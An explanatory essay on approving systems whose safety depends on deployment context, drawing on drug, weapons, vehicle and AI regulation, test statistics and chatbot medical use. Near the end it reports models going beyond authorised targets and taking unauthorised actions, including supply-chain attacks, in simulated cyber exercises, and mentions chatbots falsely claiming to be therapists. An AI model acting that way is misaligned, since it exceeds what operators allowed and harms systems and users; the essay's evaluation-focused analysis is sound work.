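# Approving a system once when its safe or lawful use depends on where and how it is deployed

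## What one approval can settle and what it leaves open

Conditional approval permits a system's use for some purposes and in some settings but not in others. Drug and road regulators grant it, armed forces grant it to themselves when they adopt a new weapon, and AI developers do something similar when they release a model with rules attached. Reviewers usually decide before general use begins, when they often cannot know who will use the system or where.

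A system that is safe in one place is not always safe in another. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A reviewer who did not know where the robot would be used would not know which safeguard to look for.

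The *approved uses* are the purposes, users and surroundings for which a review found the system acceptable. A *condition of approval* is a limit on use that someone must observe for the approval to hold. That person is often the *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts the system to use, as distinct from its maker. Reviewers in different fields consider different uses. Medical regulators start from the *intended use*, which the maker declares or the regulator infers from the maker's words and conduct. Weapons lawyers ask about *normal or expected use*, meaning the use the armed forces plan for. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is a wider category that includes use outside the declared purpose that one could predict from ordinary human behaviour.

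### What belongs to the system and what belongs to the use

Weapons law clearly distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Using poison breaks it in all circumstances. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls poison unlawful in itself, along with any weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. If a commander aims an accurate weapon at civilians, the law forbids that use but not the weapon, and no inspection of the weapon beforehand could have revealed the target.

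Many cases fall in between. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius. The radius is a fact about the weapon, but whether it makes an attack unlawful depends on how many civilians are near the target. The reviewer should approve such a weapon with conditions, which go into the rules of engagement (a military force's orders on when and how its members may use force) or into operating procedures. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja think much military AI also falls in between, because its lawfulness depends more on the circumstances of use than on its inherent characteristics. They want a review to identify the conditions for lawful use instead of ending in a plain yes or no.

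Researchers make the same argument about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into products. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing. The text of a phishing email is that of an ordinary email asking someone to follow a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model writing the email can't access. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

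*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place of deployment, and it objects to blanket statements either way. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never call work on the model useless. Their phishing example depends on the attacker dividing up the work. If the attacker instead asks one AI agent to write the email and build the fake login page, the agent has the missing context. How much can be settled in the model alone therefore depends on how much of the task passes through it.

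### Approval as a claim about risk

The distinction becomes easier to handle in symbols. Let c stand for a context, meaning a particular combination of purpose, user and surroundings. Let r(c) be the risk of one use in that context, t the highest risk the reviewer will accept, and A the set of approved uses. A conditional approval is then the claim that

r(c) < t for every context c in A.

Poison cannot be approved for any set of contexts. An accurate weapon passes in some contexts and fails in others, and most of the reviewer's work is deciding which contexts the approval should cover. The approval doesn't settle whether the system is acceptable in other contexts. The reviewer may have found them dangerous or never examined them, and a deployer who reads only the approval cannot always tell which.

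US drug law comes close to this definition. Under the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs*, officials must refuse a new drug unless adequate tests show it to be safe "under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its proposed labelling. Too little information is itself a ground for refusal, so inside A the company bears the burden of proof. Safety engineers have a similar idea, the *safety case*, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system is acceptable for a particular job in specified surroundings.

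Reviewers can try to assess a system without considering its environment, but this makes the analysis harder. Some standards, including one for cars, let engineers analyse a component separately from its use. One of the three writers advised on such an analysis, for a flat motor used in electric vehicles. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car would have been. A wide A takes a lot of work to justify, which gives makers a reason to ask for a narrow one and deployers a reason to stray outside it.

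The threshold t is seldom a published number. In *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles asks whether a self-driving system poses "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. In *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration weighs benefits against risks, and tolerates more danger in a drug for patients who have no other treatment than in one for healthy people. For weapons, r(c) is hardly a frequency, because the reviewer asks whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in c, and commanders decide the rest case by case. The inequality helps keep track of what an approval covers, but people can fill in the numbers only in some fields.

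What the public experiences is the risk across all the uses that actually take place:

R = Σ p(c) × r(c)

Here p(c) is the share of uses that take place in context c, and the sum runs over every context, including those outside A. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the reliability of image classifiers and similar software in much this way. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each cell, and combine the results according to the application's *operational profile*, its expected mix of inputs. The output is a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. They demonstrated a prototype only on simplified case studies, so the method is still some way from regulatory use, but it shows that the answer depends on both r(c) and p(c). A reviewer can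 measure r(c) on a test bench, but deployers determine p(c), mostly after the review. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), current AI evaluations give organisations limited insight into whether to deploy a system in their own setting.

The two formulas can also disagree, because a system with a low R may still fail badly in a rare context that belongs to A. The FDA describes a related tension in drug approval. It judges a drug for the intended population as a whole, and may refuse one whose serious side effects outweigh its benefits overall, even though some patients would accept the risk. If doctors can identify the patients who gain most or risk least, the agency can approve the drug for them alone. Narrowing A in this way allows approval of a drug that fails on average in the wider population. Drug approval is still looser than the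 definition above, because it doesn't require the drug to be safe for every patient in the narrower group.

### A detector in good and poor conditions

A detector's overall error rate can change a lot with the mix of conditions in which it is used. Suppose a detector makes errors in 0.1% of uses in good conditions and 5% in poor ones, and the reviewer will accept an overall error rate of up to 0.5%. The maker tests the detector on a mix of 95% good and 5% poor conditions and reports an error rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%.

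| Situation | Share in good conditions | Share in poor conditions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before approval | 95% | 5% | 0.345% |
| Deployment without a condition | 50% | 50% | 2.55% |
| Deployment with a condition that stops 80% of uses in poor conditions | 83% | 17% | 0.92% |
| Approved use only | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

The detector's average error rate in testing is within the limit. Yet if deployers use it in poor conditions half the time, it errs 2.55% of the time, more than seven times the reported rate, even though nobody has altered the device or misreported a test. A careful reviewer would have looked at the two conditions separately, seen that the 5% error rate in poor conditions is ten times the limit, and approved the detector only for good conditions, where its error rate is 0.1%.

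Suppose the approval condition stops 80% of the uses in poor conditions, and those uses do not happen at all. Out of 10,000 uses that deployers would otherwise have made, 5,000 in good conditions and 1,000 in poor ones remain, with 5 and 50 errors respectively. Errors fall from 255 to 55. But 55 errors in 6,000 uses is about 0.92%, roughly nine times the promised rate, and 50 of the 55 come from forbidden uses. To bring the error rate below the 0.5% limit, the condition would have to stop about 91% of forbidden uses. When r(c) is much higher outside the approved uses than inside them, even a small share of forbidden uses can cause most of the errors.

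Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change in the mix *subpopulation shift*. *Change is Hard* (2023) compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets from vision, language and health care. The successful methods relied on group labels for each example to choose among models, although choosing by accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without them. A reviewer benefits from test records that list the conditions for each result. With such records, the reviewer can also ask how the system performs on the worst cases, not just on average. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives a procedure for estimating performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size. In the detector's test data, the worst tenth consists of all the poor-condition cases and an equal number of good ones. Its error rate is 2.55%, the same as the rate later found in deployment.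 The match depends on the reviewer choosing a tenth, since the worst twentieth has an error rate of 5%.

All this assumes that r(c) is the same in the field as in testing. That is doubtful for language models, because the test is itself a context. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) hypothesises that training fits a model's safe behaviour to direct queries with a fixed answer format, and that a scaffold, the software a deployer wraps around the model, can expose this dependence. The study did not observe the models' training data, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is right, a reviewer may have measured r for a context that few deployers will use.

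R is also a rate per use, and one approval may cover many uses. Participants at the NSF workshop pointed out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all act unsafely because of the same fault.

### How an approval goes out of date

Even a sound approval is based on conditions on the day of the decision. The surroundings, the system, the users, the rules and the evidence can all change afterwards.

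A system's surroundings can change after approval without the reviewer's consent. Road crews move lanes and close junctions, so the California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that they have a process for continually updating their maps as the physical environment changes. For a drug, the surroundings include the other treatments available. The FDA considers these alternatives when it reassesses a drug already on the market, and a serious risk that was acceptable when patients had no other treatment may become unacceptable once a safer drug arrives, even though the old drug hasn't changed.

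With software, the system itself is more likely to change. Armed forces increasingly receive AI as a service, which the supplier updates or retrains while it is in use. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a capability new enough to need another review. Every update may change r(c), both in the contexts the developer was working on and in others it wasn't considering.

p(c) changes when new people start using a product or existing users change their habits, and inspecting the product reveals neither. After approving a drug, the FDA looks at how patients and doctors actually use it. For controlled substances such as opioids, it also weighs misuse and accidental exposure before approval, including among people who were never the intended patients.

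New rules can make an approved system unacceptable. When a state joins a treaty, a weapon it reviewed years ago may become illegal. The ICRC reports that some states let their reviewers consider likely future law, to avoid buying weapons they will soon have to scrap. In California, manufacturers of autonomous vehicles must update their driving software to comply with any change in traffic law by the day the change takes effect.

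New evidence can be a reason to revisit an approval even when nothing else has changed. Rare side effects often appear only after approval, when many more people take a drug. The U.S. Code requires officials to withdraw approval if new clinical experience, or tests by methods that did not exist at the time of approval, show that the company has not established that the drug is safe under the conditions originally approved. A drug can therefore lose its approval without proof that it is dangerous. The FDA may also lift restrictions as new evidence reduces uncertainty.

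These changes can go unnoticed, and an approval may have no end date. A California deployment permit, for example, lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. Reviewers therefore sometimes specify *re-review triggers*, changes after which the old approval is no longer enough.

### Who decides, and whom the decision binds

The detector's condition stopped only some of the forbidden uses. How many a real condition stops depends partly on whether it binds the people who decide where and how the system is deployed.

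Weapons reviewers, usually officials under a defence ministry, decide whether their state could lawfully use a weapon in the way it plans to. In the ICRC's view, the decision should bind the state, and the state cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government instead of its own.

Drug regulators decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on its label, the approved document that states its uses, doses, patients and warnings. The decision binds the company that sells the drug, but doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes.

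Road regulators decide whether a manufacturer may deploy self-driving vehicles within an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. The decision binds the manufacturer, which in California must certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain. California adopted its current rules in April 2026, and the state's DMV can now also restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather it drives in, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles were adopted on 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027. They require continuous monitoring as well as testing, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving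 cars, says UN* (2026).

AI developers decide whether to release their own general-purpose models and with what safeguards. The decision binds the developer under its own framework and its customers under a usage policy, which sets rules for what they may do with the model. McDermid and colleagues examined the frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as they stood around the start of 2025. Both companies tested for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks, and paid less attention to particular applications. McDermid and colleagues find this unsurprising because the technology is so general. The companies' approach leaves most of the contexts, and nearly all of p(c), to the customers.

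## Deciding which uses the review has to cover

Before testing anything, a reviewer has to choose the scope of the review, S, which is the set of contexts to examine. S includes the approved uses, A, and any uses the reviewer examines and rejects. The law offers three main standards for choosing S, which differ mostly in whose account of the uses counts.

### Uses that the armed forces plan for

In weapons review the standard is "normal or expected use". According to the commentary quoted in the ICRC's guide, a state does not have to "foresee or analyse all possible misuses", because soldiers could use almost any weapon unlawfully. Expected use includes how forces will fight with the weapon as well as what the designer intended, so the reviewer reads doctrine, tactics and operating procedures alongside the technical description. If a manufacturer designed a missile for use against vehicles,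 but the army's tactics include firing it at buildings, the review must cover that use too.

The standard leaves out improvisation under pressure, unplanned orders, and whatever happens after an enemy captures the weapon. This favours the armed forces, because they write the plans that the review relies on, and a state that plans only lawful uses will usually find its weapon lawful.

In April 2015 the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, raised this problem at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. It asked what guidance a review should produce so that forces use a weapon only "as intended", if the review covers only the intended circumstances of use and the reviewer does not judge individual attacks. The group's example was a weapon meant only for defence.

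The question is harder for weapons that find their own targets. According to the group, a user has less control over the effects of such a weapon if it operates for longer, covers a wider area, identifies targets by broader signs, or works among more people and objects that match those signs. A commander can change most of these without altering the hardware. A gun reviewed for guarding an empty stretch of sea for an hour could later guard a busy harbour for a week. Reviewers can attach conditions to the approval, but the group also complained that few states comply with the duty to review and that the process lacks transparency. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether an approval has conditions.

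### Uses that the maker intends

US regulations define a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling (21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 801.4 for devices). "Objective" means that the FDA can infer the intent from evidence, including what the firm says, the product's "design or composition" and the way it is sold. When the agency explained the current wording in the Federal Register (2021), its examples included a stent (a tube that holds open a passage in the body) marketed for one purpose but sized to suit another, and a device whose name, "CardioCalm", implies an effect on the heart.

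A disclaimer counts for little when other evidence of intended use contradicts it. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts, labelled "not for human consumption", while its operators knew that customers were buying it as a drug. A jury convicted them of distributing misbranded drugs. The FDA argues that if only promotional claims counted, sellers could escape review by making none or making false ones. It cites a man who sold the active ingredient of a cough medicine for recreational use. Five customers died in four months. The ingredient was not a controlled substance, so prosecutors relied on the law that depends on intended use.

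A maker's knowledge of other uses is harder to deal with. Under the old regulations, a firm that knew of an unapproved use had to supply adequate labelling for it. In 2017 the FDA tried to replace this with a test based on the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against it and it never took effect. Under the 2021 wording, the FDA will not find a new intended use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using the product for that use. Knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, such as repeated sales visits to doctors whose patients fall outside the approved group. The FDA does not treat a firm's safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence of a new intended use.

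This protection covers only products that already have at least one lawful medical use, so it favours established makers. A company with one approved use can profit as an unapproved use grows, provided it does nothing to encourage that use. Doctors remain free to prescribe the drug for the unapproved use, but those patients take it without any FDA-reviewed information on dose or risk for their condition.

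### Misuse that the maker could predict

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to assess the risks of both the *intended purpose* and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as described in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

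Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, with instructions to treat the score as one factor among several. A busy recruiter may reject everyone below a certain score. The company doesn't intend this, and a regulator looking only for intent might find none. The EU standard still requires the company to consider this use, because people under time pressure predictably take shortcuts.

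The standard still leaves out uses that no reasonable person would have predicted, and the boundary is vague. It helps people whom ordinary mistakes would harm, but providers must guess how far a court or regulator will expect them to look. The Act also classes systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, so a provider that declares a harmless purpose may never reach the step where foreseeable misuse matters.

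### Declaring a narrow use and selling into a wide one

Makers have a financial reason to declare less than they expect. Suppose evidence for an additional use costs K, the maker earns m on each sale, and it would sell n₁ units for that use with approval and n₀ without. Seeking approval pays only if

m × (n₁ − n₀) > K.

Suppose a maker earns a profit of $100 per sale, and a trial to get an additional use approved costs $20 million. With approval, the maker would sell 60,000 units a year for that use. If it could sell none without approval, the trial would be worth running, because five years of sales would earn $30 million. If it already sells 50,000 a year for the undeclared use, approval would add only $5 million over the same period, so the maker has no financial reason to run the trial. The trial might also fail, which could cost the maker sales it already has.

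Something like this happens with medicines. In *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a report for the US Congress, Bodie (2021) writes that some makers choose not to spend the money needed to add a use to a drug's label, and that they may have less reason to do so once doctors have accepted the use in practice. But a label can also be narrow because it hasn't kept up with the evidence. Bodie cites a study of 43 cancer drugs in which 56% of the 451 uses accepted by an expert reference work were missing from the labels, and many of those missing uses had good support.

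The maker of a consumer wearable can narrow the product's purpose by declaring what it is for. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands. According to the National Law Review, the agency alleged that the company was marketing a blood pressure feature without the required authorisation, and cited its references to "medical grade" insights. At the time the FDA regarded blood pressure readings as inherently medical because of their close link to hypertension. According to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the agency dropped that categorical view in January 2026 and now gives more weight to the maker's claims.

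A second analysis, Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), describes the result. A band may show blood pressure next to sleep and pulse data if the maker mentions no disease and meets the policy's other conditions. A wearable that estimates blood glucose can count as a wellness product if its maker warns diabetics and pre-diabetics not to use it. The warning excludes them from the declared use, but they have the most reason to want a glucose reading, and some may buy the product anyway. The FDA does not regard a glucose monitor with tiny needles as low-risk, even if the maker claims nothing beyond wellness.

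Makers have a serious objection to a wider scope: a review of every conceivable use would approve nothing. If A had to include every context, any product with one dangerous misuse would fail, including kitchen knives and cars. Companies made milder versions of this argument when the FDA was revising its regulations. One commenter called it unreasonable to demand studies and applications for every intended use, and others warned that treating design as evidence of intent would discourage products with several uses. The FDA answered that design had long counted as such evidence without holding back these products, and that narrowing the definition of intended use was the wrong way to reduce the burden.

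The reply is right about A but proves less about S. A reviewer can examine a use without having to accept it. A reviewer who expects diabetics to buy the glucose wearable can test how far its readings mislead them, then require a design change or a clearer warning, or refuse approval. The real limit on S is the cost of evidence. A trial for every group of patients would be ruinously expensive, but spending a few days looking at how people use similar wearables would not. So the makers' argument supports ranking uses and leaving some out of the review, but it gives little support for covering only the uses the maker declares.

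### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case because they have no specific purpose to review. A company may offer one as an assistant for almost anything and say it is not for diagnosis or treatment, yet leave it able to answer a question about chest pain. The intended-use standard then covers either no medical uses or, if the regulator infers intent from behaviour, a very large number.

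Two FDA documents from January 2026 set out the agency's current approach to health software. *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for healthy living. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA reissued it on 29 January, three weeks after the previous version. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes both documents as a relaxation of the FDA's approach, while Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) describes the changes as mostly tighter definitions and added examples.

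Neither the rules for general wellness products nor the decision-support exemption obviously covers a chatbot that advises patients about illness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not legally a device. If it links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules. These wellness rules would cover a chatbot that suggests an earlier bedtime, but not one that tells a user whether a lump is likely to be cancer. The decision-support exemption, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains, is for software that makes recommendations to a health care professional, so it doesn't apply when the user is the patient.

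Even so, commercial chatbots remain outside FDA oversight, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but none that used generative AI. The most likely explanation is that chatbot makers declare no medical intended use, and software without one needs no exemption. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive described most generative AI tools in health as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that turns users' readings into personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no submission to the agency.

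The FDA's regulations would let it go further. A disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use, and the protection for firms that merely know about other uses does not extend to a product with no authorised medical use. A chatbot developer therefore has less protection here than a drug company whose medicine doctors prescribe off-label. Design might also count. Training a model with doctors' help to interpret symptoms would resemble sizing the stent for an undeclared purpose.

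The court cases are a poor match for chatbots, however. Buyers of synthetic marijuana had little use for it as incense, whereas people use chatbots to write letters and computer code, and a medical question may be one request among hundreds. A court could reasonably conclude that a developer who knows users ask medical questions still intends the chatbot as a general tool. It could also treat the medical function separately from the rest. It is also unclear whose statement a chatbot's answer is. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. If a court attributed those statements to the company, they would be direct medical claims, regardless of the terms of service.

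Disclaimers have not kept people from using the tools for health. Agnew cited a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. The figure is self-reported, counts users rather than conversations, covers only one part of medicine, and does not measure how often the advice helped or harmed. It is still enough to decide the review's scope, because a use that nearly one user in four reports is part of normal use. A review that left it out because the maker had disclaimed it would miss much of what the product does.

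The three standards therefore give different results for the same chatbot. A reviewer applying the weapons standard would include mental health use, since the developer can expect it. A reviewer applying the FDA's standard would have to argue that the developer intended that use, which the agency has not yet done for the big commercial products. Under the EU standard, the use is clearly foreseeable, but the duty to assess it might not apply if the provider's declared purpose kept the system out of the high-risk class.

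In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). It does not commit the agency to anything, and the FDA's web page for the paper, which is titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that it is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

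The dispute is partly about whether a product should come under review because of what its maker says about it or because of what it does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, but opposes regulating tools outside the legal definition of a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The Chamber's position gives developers a clear line to plan around, but that same line preserves their incentive to disclaim medical use. Abinader's position would remove that incentive, but could bring almost any chatbot into medical review unless regulators limited it to certain functions.

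### A test for scope

A reviewer can avoid both extremes by looking for uses in three places. The first is the maker's and deployers' plans, which include sales targets and training material as well as the declared purpose. The second is the record of similar products already in use. The third is the product's design, since people tend to do what it makes easy.

| Where to look | Glucose wearable | General-purpose chatbot | Defensive gun system |
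|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Tracking the effect of meals | Writing, coding, general questions | Guarding a base |
| Similar products | Use by diabetics to manage their illness | Mental-health support, questions about symptoms | Moves to other sites during a campaign |
| Design | A continuous reading that anyone can act on | Fluent answers to any medical question | A mobile mount and adjustable target settings |

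The entries are illustrations, and a real review would need evidence for each. The maker writes the plans but has much less control over the other two sources, which makes it harder to narrow the review by declaring only certain uses. The record of similar products is the most informative of the three sources where it exists, but it is weakest for a truly new product. For AI models, developers hold the best records, so a reviewer may have to demand them.

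The list of uses will be longer than anyone can test. One way to shorten it is to estimate how much each use adds to the overall risk by multiplying its share of total use, p(c), by its failure rate, r(c). If the limit is an error rate of 0.5%, a use that makes up 2% of the total and fails 10% of the time adds 0.2 percentage points, or two-fifths of the limit, and deserves a proper study. A use that makes up 0.01% of the total and fails equally often adds 0.001 points, and the reviewer can normally leave it out. Where a single failure could kill many people, the reviewer should weight it by severity and include even rare uses. These estimates will be rough, but a reviewer who writes them down can check them later against actual use.

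A maker can narrow the review by limiting what its product can do. The FDA may decline to review a software function that a firm has built into a device but locked, and the firm must then obtain any authorisation it needs before unlocking the function. A chatbot developer could similarly block requests for a diagnosis. The developer would lose some users, and others would find ways around the block, so the reviewer would have to test how well the block works before leaving diagnosis out of the review.

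## Testing when the conditions of use cannot all be listed

Even a short list of uses covers a huge number of situations. For example, people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms write in many languages, and some leave out the symptom that matters most. Reviewers can test only a sample of these situations, so it helps to know how much they can conclude when the system passes every test.

### What a run of clean trials proves

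Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up slightly. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. One failure in those 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%. Even so, about one in twenty systems with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure.

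Rare harms take a lot of testing to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

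Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. If a model fails a question however the tester words it, testing ten questions in thirty wordings each is closer to running ten trials than 300. A maker who fixes each failure and then reruns the same 300 cases can't use the formula either, because the fixes have tuned the system to those cases.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. The detector described earlier has about a 35% chance of completing 300 trials on its maker's mix without an error. If it did, the reviewer would correctly conclude that it errs less than 1% of the time on that mix, but would have learned little about poor conditions, because only about 15 of the trials would have taken place in them. Fifteen trials without an error rule out only failure rates above about 18%.

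### Six trials instead of 307,200

Testing every combination of conditions separately takes many trials. Ten yes/no factors, such as night or day and rain or no rain, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 300 trials each, that is 307,200 trials, or about seven months at one a minute. Road regulators shorten the list by approving a vehicle only for its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in, but that domain still contains many combinations.

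Software engineers often use *combinatorial testing* instead, which covers every combination of a few factors at a time. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 180 to cover. Since one trial covers 45 of them at once, a good design needs very few trials. Six are enough for ten factors, here labelled A to J:

| Trial | Factors set to yes (all others no) |
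|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Every factor is "yes" in trial 1 and in two of the other five trials, with a different two for each factor. There are ten ways to choose two trials out of five, so this works for up to ten factors. For any two factors, every combination of "yes" and "no" appears in at least one trial.

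The method works well on ordinary software because most known faults need only one or two factors to trigger them. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that one or two factors accounted for 97% of the failures examined in medical devices and 70% of those in a web server. None of the failures needed more than six factors.

Six trials can still miss a failure that depends on three factors. If A is night, B is rain and E is street lighting, a camera that fails only on dry, unlit roads at night would pass, because no trial sets A to "yes" and both B and E to "no". Twelve trials can cover every combination of three factors, but they miss some combinations of four.

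The six trials also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they don't reflect how often each condition occurs in use. One trial per combination is also too few when a system's behaviour varies from run to run. If a language model fails 10% of the time in some combination, a single trial misses the problem nine times out of ten. Repeating each of the six trials 300 times would take 1,800 trials and bound the failure rate in only six of the 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing is therefore most useful for finding faults early, before the reviewer spends money on estimating a rate.

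### Choosing what to vary

No test design can cover a factor that nobody thought to list. The reviewer can look for factors in the same places as for uses, which are plans, similar products and the system's design. The most important factors are those that could plausibly cause failure and that deployers can change after the review. For an AI model, these include the tools it can use, the software around it and whether its safeguards are switched on.

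The reviewer must then decide whether to sample typical conditions or bad ones. Sampling typical conditions gives an estimate of overall risk but may include almost none of the cases that matter, while sampling bad conditions reveals weaknesses without showing how common they are. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the tests and limits of a model it released in September, includes tests built from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In another test, an attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, so the per-attempt rate would greatly understate the risk from repeated attempts.

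A compromise is to test a fixed number of cases in each important condition, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. For the detector, 300 trials in good conditions and 300 in poor ones would give a usable estimate for both. Sampling at random from the maker's original mix would take about 6,000 trials to include 300 in poor conditions. The reviewer can also use the separate estimates to recalculate the overall rate if the mix changes.

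The choice of test conditions can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with Astra's cyber safeguards off and found that Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Both results can be true because the scenarios differed, but a reviewer who had seen only one of them would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model was safer. A 0% rate should also be reported with its sample size, because no failures in 50 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

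A good test record states how many trials took place in each condition, which factors stayed fixed and which safeguards were on. It also marks untested conditions as untested, because a later reader may mistake a blank for a pass. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution would be more useful to deployers if it came with a list of the settings OpenAI had not tried. Later that month, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test.

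### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Epic, a US company that makes electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported that the model had an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

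*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis.

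The study covered one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which accounts for some of the gap. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needed to know how it would perform on its own patients, and Epic's figures were a poor guide to that in Michigan.

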